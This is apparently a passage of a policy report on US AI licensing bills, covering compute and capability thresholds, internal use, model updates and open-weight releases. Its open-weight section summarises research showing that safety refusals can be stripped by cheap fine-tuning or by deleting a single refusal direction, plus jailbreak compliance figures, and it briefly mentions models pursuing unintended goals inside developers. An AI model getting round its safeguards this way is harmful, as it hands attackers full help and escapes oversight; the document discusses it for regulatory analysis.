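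Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders that same week for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Another bill, to create an AI Safety Board, provided for 45 days of access to models before release, compared with 30 days in Trump's voluntary framework. Senator Ted Cruz blocked that bill in late September. Early access gives officials time to find a reason to object, though it does not amount to approval.

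On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, outlined six principles to guide legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Her framework is not a bill and requires nothing of developers. It may matter more after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, when she would be in line to lead the committee.

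### What happens in January

The Congress that received these proposals ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Schiff, Trahan and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills. Democratic control should make hearings and committee votes easier to get. Republican support will still matter because the president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

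The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors, the SAFE AI Act has one, and the MONITOR Act has none. Obernolte could bring some Republicans back to Trahan's bill. Given his record, he would probably want in return limits on state law, which the House Democrats' AI commission and the September coalition had fought to keep out.

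## Which models and developers should need a licence?

A licensing law needs a rule for deciding which developers have to apply. Legislators can base the rule on the compute used to train a model, what the model can do, how big the developer is, or what people use the model for. The table shows how each rule would apply to five imaginary models. The compute rule covers models above 10^26 operations, and the capability rule covers models that do well on a test of hacking. The size rule covers companies that the July FRONTIER Act would class as large. The use rule covers AI that runs hospitals and other critical services.

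| Model | Compute | Capability | Developer's size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and can attack hospitals | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Heron Mini, a small model that Heron's developer trained on Heron's answers and that hacks almost as well | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A startup's imitation of Heron Mini | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
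| A large company's big general-purpose model, poor at hacking | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A small company's program for scheduling hospital appointments | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Heron and its two relatives are dangerous, and the last two models are harmless. The capability rule classifies all five correctly, but only under the table's assumption that the hacking test works. The use rule classifies four incorrectly, because criminals who attack a hospital with Heron won't apply for a licence. The use rule would perform better if the concern were careless use of AI in medicine or hiring.

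### Counting operations

Engineers usually estimate training compute with the formula C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters, or weights, that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. The formula multiplies by 6 because training takes about six operations per token for each weight used. Predicting the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more operations.

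Under a licensing threshold of 10^26 training operations, a model with 10^12 active parameters would not need a licence if it trained on 15 × 10^12 tokens, which takes 9 × 10^25 operations. It would need one if it trained on 20 × 10^12 tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26. The cutoff is about 16.7 × 10^12 tokens, though the model does not suddenly become more dangerous at that point. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research had found models above 10^26 especially likely to be catastrophic. Most supporters of California's SB 1047 treated the number as a rough way to identify the generation after GPT-4.

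The July FRONTIER Act might still cover the smaller model, because it also counts the compute used in post-training, which follows the main training run, shapes the model's behaviour and teaches it to reason. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers in 2025 put post-training at 10% to 20% of total compute. At 10%, the model's total is exactly 10^26, and the bill covers only models above that figure. At 20%, the total is about 1.13 × 10^26 and the bill covers it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that a law would have to settle, such as whether to count a run that failed and had to restart, or the compute used to generate artificial training text. Developers near the threshold would have a reason to choose the answers that suited them, and officials could waste a lot of time auditing those choices.

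But most models are far from the threshold, and their compute is fairly easy to check. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, but can only forecast what the model will be able to do. Officials can compare the compute figure with the number of chips and the length of the training run. They would need the power to demand these records, because Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that several developers had published too little for a direct estimate. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, reports that California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the three states and the June federal draft largely agreed on the 10^26 definition.

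The main problem with compute is that it becomes a worse measure of danger as algorithms improve. The 44-fold fall in the compute needed to train image classifiers amounts to a halving about every 15 months. If language models improved at that rate, after two and a half years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a quarter of the compute, and would not need a licence.

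Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when someone uses it. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks the longer it runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large one. That question has looked less theoretical since the summer of 2026, when, according to the Americans for Responsible Innovation coalition letter, there was a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents".

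Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, makes it even easier to stay below the threshold. Suppose Heron Mini has 5 × 10^10 parameters and is trained on 10^13 tokens generated by Heron. Its training takes 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per Heron parameter per token, or 2 × 10^25 in total. Even if a law counted both, the total would be 2.3 × 10^25, and Heron Mini would still not need a licence. To cover it, the law would also have to count the operations used to train Heron, and do the same for every other model trained on Heron's output.

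Finally, the count leaves out the common software tools that make Heron dangerous.

A fixed threshold covers more harmless models as time passes. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP of training compute. It projected about 10 such models by the start of 2026, about 30 (plausibly 10 to 80) by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These counts exclude variants made by post-training an existing model, so a law that treated each variant separately would cover more. By 2030, most of the 200 will probably be ordinary products, far less capable than the best models of the time.

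### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold would deal with Heron Mini directly. President Trump's June order uses one, based on a classified test of hacking. A bill from the same month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also lists dangerous abilities, including finding and exploiting software flaws on a scale that threatens public safety and automating AI research without being prompted. The bill concerns reporting, but a licensing law could borrow the list. That law would have to define what counts as "materially" speeding up an attack, because the bill uses that word and courts would struggle to interpret it.

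Ability is much harder to check than compute, because a developer has to test a model thoroughly to find out whether the law requires it to submit the model for tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, when measuring them is hardest, and that experts disagree about which ones matter. They also worry that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a model under the law, developers will have an incentive not to look. That would be harmful because the public depends on the companies for much of what it knows about these dangers.

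Legislators could remove most of that incentive by combining two rules. Every model above a fairly low compute threshold would have to undergo outside tests, and only those that showed a dangerous ability would need a licence. A mistake in setting the threshold would then matter less, since the developer of a harmless model would lose only the time the tests took. This seems better than either rule alone. A threshold of 10^24 would bring in Heron Mini, but there would be many models to test. In May 2025 Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23.

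### Regulating the use

IBM's Christina Montgomery and Governor Newsom both wanted rules that depend on how people use AI. Such rules can cover a small model used for a risky task and exempt a large one used for a harmless task. They can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have made developers, distributors and users of AI, except small businesses, write risk plans and impact assessments when a system could materially affect someone's access to things like jobs, loans or insurance. The bill counted the small steps leading up to a decision as part of the decision. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

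Better drafting could fix that, but a use rule would still be unsuitable for frontier models. A model's tendency to deceive people comes from its training, and a customer usually can't detect or correct it. Checking compliance would also be hard, because officials would have to monitor thousands of users instead of a few developers. A use licence makes sense for a hospital that wants a model to prescribe drugs, but it doesn't let officials decide whether Heron should be on the market.

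### Regulating the company

Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would base coverage on the developer. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimated that the United States had five to ten companies at the frontier. They did not propose a licence, and left open what the companies would have to do, mentioning possibilities that range from publishing safety information to the constant inspections and operating licences of nuclear power.

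Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a medicine. Regulators can judge a medicine as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a whole bank because a failure in one part can make its other products risky overnight. In AI, a foreign government might steal an algorithm and use it to build its own powerful model, or a disloyal employee might sabotage the systems that keep a model under control. A company might also own one model that is good at acting alone and another that contains a lot of information about biological weapons, neither of them very dangerous without the other. Reviewing one model at a time could miss all of these risks.

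A developer's size, measured by its spending, is also easier to check than a model's capabilities. Companies already keep accounts, and the list of big spenders changes more slowly than the list of big models. A high enough spending threshold would exempt startups.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that cheating would be obvious among so few firms. The July FRONTIER Act deals with this by adding up the spending of affiliates. The second objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less, like the startup with its imitation of Heron Mini. They admit that they have no "very good answer" to this, but argue that the leading companies would still need special rules even then. That is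 probably true, but it doesn't address the risk from the startup.

A dollar threshold also goes out of date. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. On that measure, the $1 billion rule would not have covered Anthropic in 2023, although it was already a leading developer.

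A rule based on company size also can't determine which of a large company's releases need approval, so Congress would still need a rule about models.

The July FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It covers developers that train a model above 10^26 operations, and their duties grow with their revenue and spending. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The bill's lower spending threshold is $1 billion over three years, which is stricter than Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in one year. Heron's developer, which spent $2 billion over three years, counts as large under the bill but would fall outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule if it spent the money evenly.

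The upper figure, $10 billion over three years, no longer covers only the largest companies. Part of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers, which the bill presumably would not count as development. But even if only a third of its spending counted, Anthropic would pass $10 billion in about nine months.

The revenue figures also leave a gap. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending figures. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would therefore stay in the bottom tier and need no published safety framework or auditor, however powerful its models were. The June draft was worse in this respect because it exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less. Sponsors could protect startups with the spending figure alone, since a company that spends $1 billion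 on AI is not small in any relevant sense.

### Models that stay inside the company

A licence required only for release lets a developer use its own model while awaiting approval. Heron's developer could have used the model to write company software and help design its next model during the eleven-week review, while everyone else waited for access. Slower reviews would increase this advantage.

Internal use can also be more dangerous than external use. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case in which a model has goals its developer did not intend, and the developer uses it to build new models or monitor the company's own security. A fault in that model could spread to everything the company makes afterwards. The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in September that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

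The case against requiring permission to use models internally is mostly practical. A developer has to run a model to learn anything about it, and training produces many checkpoints, so if each needed approval, officials would have to license experiments. Breaches would also be hard to detect, because customers would not see an unlicensed model that was used only inside the company.

A workable rule might let developers run new models freely in a closed test environment but require permission before they connect one to the company's real code, its security systems or the internet. This rule would also cover another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company that quietly uses a model to trade on the financial markets. It would work only if officials could check the test environment, and the SAFE AI Act would already place officials on the developer's premises.

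The July FRONTIER Act would regulate internal use more lightly. Large developers would have to cover decisions about internal use in their safety frameworks and report any catastrophic risk from that use. In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Officials would depend on companies' own reports to know when to act.

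### When does a model become a new one?

Nobody could run an AI service if every retraining, new tool or adjusted filter needed a new licence, but if no changes did, a developer could get approval for a weak model and then turn it into a strong one.

The July FRONTIER Act requires a new public report after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if that change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This is rather circular, since a developer may not know whether a change calls for an assessment until it has done part of one. The definition also focuses on deployment and does not clearly cover retraining. The sponsors left the details to the new under secretary, who would have 180 days to write criteria.

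Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone can write a good definition of when a changed model becomes a new one. A strict definition would cover trivial changes, and a looser one could miss the changes that matter. They would have each large developer report regularly on any new abilities it had found in any of its models, and report major decisions in between, so that the law would not need to define where one model ends and another begins. This works well for disclosure but helps less with licensing a model, because the licence has to specify what the developer may release.

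An agency could base its rule on test results instead. Suppose that Heron succeeded in 5% of simulated attacks on hospitals when the agency approved it. The developer would repeat the test after each update, and would need a new licence if the rate rose above, say, 8%. The developer would have to compare each update with the version that the agency approved. If it compared each monthly update only with the one before, twelve relative increases of 5% would each look minor, though together they would raise the success rate by 80%, to about 9%.

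Updates that repair a safeguard should be treated separately. When someone finds a way round Heron's refusals, the developer should be able to release a fix that day and have officials review it afterwards. Otherwise the more dangerous version would stay in use until officials approved the fix.

Customers' changes are harder to oversee, because the agency can't review every company that connects Heron to a database or fine-tunes it (trains it a little further for a special purpose). Testing would catch some of the danger if it followed Salvador's rule that testers should use whatever future users will have. The licence could also limit what customers may do, but those limits would not hold once the weights were public.

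### Moving the threshold

Any compute threshold legislators choose will soon be outdated. Epoch AI's median projection is that the compute used in the largest training runs will grow 4.6-fold a year, or about 21-fold in two years. The July FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years, and a change could not take effect until 180 days after publication.

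The bill would also let the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. That protects small developers from an agency that wants more power, but it fits badly with the bill's requirement that the under secretary take account of better algorithms when setting the compute threshold. Better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

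California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, with a board's approval. The June federal draft required CAISI's director to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2028.

Congress is too slow to make every change. An agency is faster and knows more, but the companies will press it to raise the threshold, and its own officials may want to lower it. One sensible division would let the agency raise the threshold by ordinary rule-making but lower it only temporarily unless Congress agrees. The agency could then respond to something like Heron Mini without gaining permanent power over thousands of small developers.

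Congress could instead write a formula into the law, such as a threshold at one-tenth of the largest known training run. In Epoch AI's median projection, about 11 notable models would exceed that threshold in 2030, which an agency could probably handle. But the formula makes sense only if a model becomes safe to leave alone once others are far ahead of it. At the projected rate of growth, the largest model in the world would fall below the threshold after about 18 months. It would still be just as good at attacking a hospital, and the hospital might still not have repaired its software. However, the licence might provide very little protection by then, since Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability.

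## What would licensing mean for open-weight models?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the model, and most licence conditions depend on that control. In the Heron example, the agency approved the model as a monitored service with its weights kept private. Suppose the developer had asked to publish the weights instead.

### Why the usual conditions fail

Under Salvador's design, a licence sets out who may use the model and what monitoring the developer must maintain. If the weights are published, people run Heron on their own computers and the developer never sees their requests, so it cannot cut off a user who starts using the model to attack hospitals. If someone finds a fault, the developer can publish a repaired version, but criminals will keep the old one. If the agency revokes the licence, the developer has to take the file off its website, but copies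 already downloaded will keep working.

Heron's refusals would not last long either. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200. They trained a small set of extra weights on a single graphics processor, and the model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues described a method that needs no such training. In each of 13 open chat models, they found one pattern of internal activity that led the model to refuse. When they deleted it, the models complied, with little loss of other abilities.

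When Heron was offered as a service, its safety case depended on the model refusing harmful requests and on staff cutting off attackers who got past those refusals. Once the weights are published, nobody monitors how the model is used and a criminal can remove the refusals, so every attacker gets Heron's full help.

### Judging the worst plausible version

An agency that licenses open weights therefore has to judge the most dangerous version that someone else could plausibly make. OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how researchers trained the model to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking, letting it browse the web for biology tasks and practise on hacking challenges. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI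 model that fell below the company's threshold for high risk, and it added little to what other open models could already do. An agency using this test would probably have licensed gpt-oss.

The hard part is deciding which modifications are plausible. A criminal might spend $200 modifying a model, and a hostile government might spend millions. Under the final version of California's SB 1047, the original developer remained partly responsible for a modified model unless someone else had put more than $10 million and a large amount of compute into further training.

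The agency also has to allow for better tools in later years, because published weights can't be recalled. Suppose it accepts models that, with their safeguards removed, succeed in up to 10% of simulated attacks on hospitals. Testers get a modified Heron to succeed in 6%, but expect new software tools to double that figure within two years. The agency could approve Heron as a service and retest it every few months, but it would have to reject an open-weight release because the expected 12% is over the limit.

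A model can therefore get a licence for open release only if its risks would be acceptable without safeguards, with a safety margin for what people later learn to do with it. Every application for a model above that level of risk fails, whatever the developer promises. For the most capable models, a licensing law would amount to a ban on publishing weights, even without a provision on weights.

Developers might avoid this by building models that lack the dangerous ability. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted relearning the material, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use the information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool, so the method would protect less against a knowledgeable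 attacker. It also suits biology better than hacking, because most doctors don't need a model that can explain how to make a virus more contagious, but programmers do need one that can recognise software flaws.

### The case for open weights

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made an early and influential case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Howard argued that a general-purpose model is more like a computer or a printing press than a finished product, so nobody can guarantee that people will use it safely. A regulator that insists on a guarantee will end up keeping the full model away from the public, while the company's staff and the officials who oversee them can still use it without restrictions. If AI is as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear, this gives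 a few people enormous power over everyone else, and gives others a strong reason to steal the model or seize the institutions that control it. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and let many people study the models and build defences.

The argument is strongest when the danger is concentrated power. A government that wanted to spy on its citizens would gain a lot from a model that only it could use in full. The argument is weaker for epidemics, because millions of honest users with the same model cannot necessarily stop one person who releases a virus. A vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than an infection takes to spread. Cybersecurity is in between. Defenders can use Heron to find flaws too, but a hospital has to install each fix before an attacker gets in.

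Events in 2026 added a practical argument for open-weight models, which is that they make users less dependent on suppliers. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June, its customers lost access for 18 days because of an order unrelated to their conduct. A business running a downloaded model would have been unaffected. Hospitals and law firms also have privacy reasons to keep data on their own machines, and small companies can adapt an open model without asking its maker.

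Researchers also need weights. Arditi and colleagues could find the refusal pattern only because they could look inside the models, and the same access helps people build better safeguards. *Position* (2025) proposes a compromise in which frontier laboratories would have to publish scaled-down "analog" models for research but would keep their largest models private. The paper argues that understanding models more deeply would allow both more safety and more innovation. A licensing agency could make such a release a condition of approving the large model. It would still have to test the small one, because a small model like Heron Mini can hack almost as well as a large one.

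The companies' positions roughly follow their commercial interests. Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, organised an open letter after the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, according to a July 2026 article by Masnick on the news site Techdirt. Most of the industry signed. OpenAI and Google joined days later, but Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes the models good.

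### How much does a release add?

Much of the argument depends on what to compare an open model with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed measuring marginal risk, the danger that open models add to what closed models, web search and other tools already pose. In its six-step method, an analyst names a specific threat, estimates how serious it is without open models, and looks at the existing defences. The analyst then asks what evidence there is that open models make the threat worse, how easily defences could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

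When they applied the method to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and bioweapons, they found that most had skipped some of these steps. Many had shown that a model could produce something harmful without showing that it made the harm easier to cause. Guha and colleagues found the same weakness in warnings about chatbots and pathogens.

President Biden's executive order on AI had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study open-weight models. The resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on risks and act if they grew, possibly by restricting access to some weights. Opponents of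 licensing often cite the finding that restrictions were not justified. That finding was about the models available at the time, the largest of which, Meta's Llama 3.1, had been released only a week earlier.

Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but it depends heavily on timing. Suppose criminals carry out 20 successful attacks on hospitals a year, and publishing Heron's weights would raise the number to 60, a marginal risk of 40 attacks. Six months later, a foreign company publishes a model nearly as good, which raises the expected number to 56 a year even if Heron is never published. Publishing Heron would then add only 4. On this reasoning, the agency should refuse an application made before the foreign release but might approve one made after it.

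The same reasoning can go badly wrong over a series of releases. If ten developers each publish a model that adds 4 attacks, the total goes from 20 to 60, yet no single release looks dangerous. An agency could guard against this by limiting the total increase since a fixed date, though it would then have to refuse a license to a developer whose own model added only a few attacks.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives leaves this choice unclear. One clause excludes information that people can already get from somewhere other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot point to a rival's chatbot as the existing source. But the definition of the weapons risk refers to "assistance that is not publicly available" without mentioning foundation models. A developer could argue that any help a free Chinese model provides is publicly available. A court would probably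 read the clauses together and reject the argument, but Congress could easily settle the question in the text.

### What open models can do now

The evidence has changed since the NTIA's report, mainly in cybersecurity. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware that it linked to a Russian state hacking group. LameHug sent requests to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and received commands for searching the victim's computer. A skilled programmer could have written those commands in advance, so the marginal risk in that case was small.

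That September CAISI tested the safeguards on models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) reports that when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Stronger safeguards would have made some difference on DeepSeek's own service, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

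Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so if the same lag applied to it, an open model about as good at hacking would arrive in October or November. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected defenders, but nobody could restrict an open model this way once its weights were available to download.

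In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. This supports the case for requiring licenses for open-weight models, though it also shows that offering a model only through a service does not stop criminals from using it. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

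Open models increasingly help real attackers, though no known catastrophe has come from one. The NTIA's conclusion is still defensible if a government should act only on harm that has already happened. But nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, so it seems more sensible to consider what next year's open models will probably be able to do. Closed models already give a fair idea of that.

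### Five possible rules

A licensing law could treat open weights in several ways. The table applies five rules to Heron and to a small, harmless open model.

| Rule | Heron's weights | A small, harmless model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | The agency refuses a licence | Needs a licence if it meets the law's general threshold | Delays harmless releases |
| Full exemption | Anyone may publish them | Free to publish | Leaves out the releases that are hardest to undo |
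| Exemption below a capability level | The agency refuses a licence | Free to publish after a test | Depends on testing modified versions well |
| Staged release | A service first, and weights later if the risk falls | The same stages, but faster | Weights may leak during the early stages |
| Duties on hosting platforms | Large sites may not carry them | Sites carry it after a check | Copies circulate elsewhere |

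Fully exempting open-weight models from licensing would reward developers for choosing the riskiest form of release. If the agency refused to let Heron's developer sell it as a monitored service, the developer could publish the weights without permission. The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem. It exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

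Exempting models below a capability level fits the purpose of licensing better. It would leave most open models alone, including those that students and small companies use, and let the agency focus on the few that could do great harm after modification. Wallace and colleagues showed that a well-funded company can test for this risk. A university that publishes a model could not easily afford the same tests, so the agency would have to run them itself or pay for them.

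Staged release has a precedent in GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI published in four steps in 2019, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November. OpenAI watched for misuse between releases and reported no strong evidence of it. A frontier model might first be offered as a monitored service, then have its weights released to vetted researchers, and finally to everyone. The researcher stage is the most vulnerable to leaks. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked within a week of their release to researchers.

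A licence could deal with staged release by naming the permitted form of release. Ball's draft statute lists open weights as one "distribution mode", alongside a hosted service and a model that runs on the user's own device. A developer would then need a new licensing decision to move from a hosted service to open weights. This also partly answers the earlier question of when a model counts as new, because publishing the weights would always be a significant change.

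Duties on hosting platforms would support the other rules. Most people download models from a handful of sites, the best known of which is run by the American company Hugging Face. A site could ask for proof of a licence before listing a large model, and take down models whose licence the agency had refused. It could also watch for misuse when it runs models for its users. LameHug reached Qwen through Hugging Face's service, so the company could in principle have cut it off.

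Finding every copy is harder. A site can recognise an identical file by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and users routinely compress models and merge them with others. To find altered copies, a site would have to compare the weights themselves, and people avoiding the check could share Heron directly with each other. Hosting duties would mainly keep a refused model away from casual users.

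### What the bills would do

Earlier bills in Congress treated open release like any other deployment. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 defined deploying a system to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system", according to the text on Congress.wiki. Under the bill, a developer could not have published the weights of a covered model without taking part in the government's testing.

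The July FRONTIER Act takes the same approach but omits the testing. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which describes publishing the weights. It also lists releasing a weight as an example of a change that can count as a "substantial modification". A company that had first offered Heron as a service and then published the weights would therefore have to publish a second report if the change called for a new risk assessment. Neither the definitions nor the reporting duties treat open models differently. Large developers have to explain how they secure "nonpublic" weights, which implies that some weights will be public.

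The text seems less developed on what happens after a model is released. A startup might download an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and spend a few thousand dollars adapting it for hospitals. The text could be read as making the startup a frontier developer, because it has trained a model whose total compute is above the 10^26 threshold, or as covering only companies whose own training passes that figure. Ball's draft is clearer: whoever fine-tunes a model is the developer of the new version. That is fair to the original developer if the change is large. But if someone spends $200 to remove a model's refusals, this rule would put the whole duty on the person least likely to obey it.

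The AI Kill Switch Act could prevent open releases without explicitly banning them. If the shutdown duty that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes covers every copy, no developer could publish a covered system's weights and still comply. SB 1047 raised the same problem, and its final version required shutdown only for models the developer still controlled. That made open release possible again, but the duty then offered no protection against copies outside the developer's control.

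Publishing a model's weights counts as releasing it, so it would need approval under the MONITOR Act as Hashim and colleagues describe it, unless the Act makes an exception. The effect on open-weight models would then depend on whether the regulator evaluates them with or without their safeguards. If it evaluated only the developer's version, with safeguards intact, it might approve a model that users could quickly make dangerous by removing those safeguards.

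The SAFE AI Act would apparently let a developer go ahead if the commerce secretary did nothing. A late decision still helps with a service, because the company can switch the model off, but a decision on open weights that comes a week late may be worthless. The case for a true licence is therefore stronger for open weights than for any other kind of release. Congress could require approval for publishing the weights of the most capable models and leave services under the lighter rule.

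The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model, including an open-weight one, to come with disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These protections would let a developer overturn a wrongful refusal and then publish its weights, but no appeal could undo a wrongful approval once the weights were public. Free-speech claims about publishing weights would be another reason to involve the courts.

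### Models from abroad

A US licensing requirement would be easiest to enforce against American developers, but the leading open-weight models come from China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories "the global default for open-weight AI". Developers who want a model they can download and alter increasingly start with a Chinese one.

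American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated in 2025 that 20% to 30% of the startups he saw used open models and that about 80% of those used Chinese ones, which would be 16% to 24% of the startups he saw. These figures are one investor's rough impression. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that large companies were also adopting the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

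A licensing law could legally cover a Chinese developer. The July FRONTIER Act applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a frontier model. In practice, the government could fine a company like Alibaba, which does business in the United States, but it could collect nothing from a laboratory with no American assets that posts its model weights on a server in Hangzhou.

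The US government has more power over Americans who use the file. Officials could forbid American sites to host it, American cloud companies to offer it and federal contractors to use it. The House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Commerce Department set a precedent in 2024 when it banned sales and updates of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Existing customers had to switch because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, whereas a downloaded model needs no updates or contact with its maker.

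All these measures work best on law-abiding businesses, which mostly aren't the ones the licence is meant to stop. A criminal in another country who wants to attack an American hospital can download a Chinese model from a Chinese site without using anything US officials control. If that model is as good as Heron, refusing Heron a licence does nothing to protect the hospital from him.

This objection is serious, but its strength depends on how far open Chinese models lag behind leading American ones. If the best open Chinese model is six months behind in hacking, refusing to license the open release of a leading American model gives hospitals about six months to fix their software. If the lag in biology is greater, there is perhaps longer to prepare for dangers there. If the lag shrinks to a few weeks, the benefit almost disappears. Refusing to license American open models that already trail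 the Chinese ones would protect hardly anyone.

The lag also depends partly on American companies. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. A licence for a closed model could require its developer to detect and block such copying. Publishing the weights of a leading American model would eliminate the lag, since any foreign laboratory could build on it the same day.

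A badly designed licence could still make the problem worse. If American developers had to wait months to publish models that were no better than Chinese ones, more American companies would choose the Chinese ones, which nobody in Washington had tested. The House chairs wanted the government to build up American open models, and the Manhattan Institute proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. A licensing law could offer a similar protection by guaranteeing a decision within two weeks for any open model whose most dangerous modified version would add little risk beyond that of models people can already download. The agency would still need to limit the total increase in risk, because otherwise the least careful foreign developer would in effect decide what Americans may publish.

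## What would licensing cost, and who would bear it?

The agency would need enough staff to keep a promise to decide within two weeks, and somebody would have to pay them. Developers would have to prepare applications and wait for decisions, and the public would go without products that are delayed or never built. Researchers have published rough estimates of what the regulator and outside audits would cost. The only evidence on the effects of waiting comes from two short episodes in 2026, and nobody has a good estimate of what the public would lose.

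### Preparing an application

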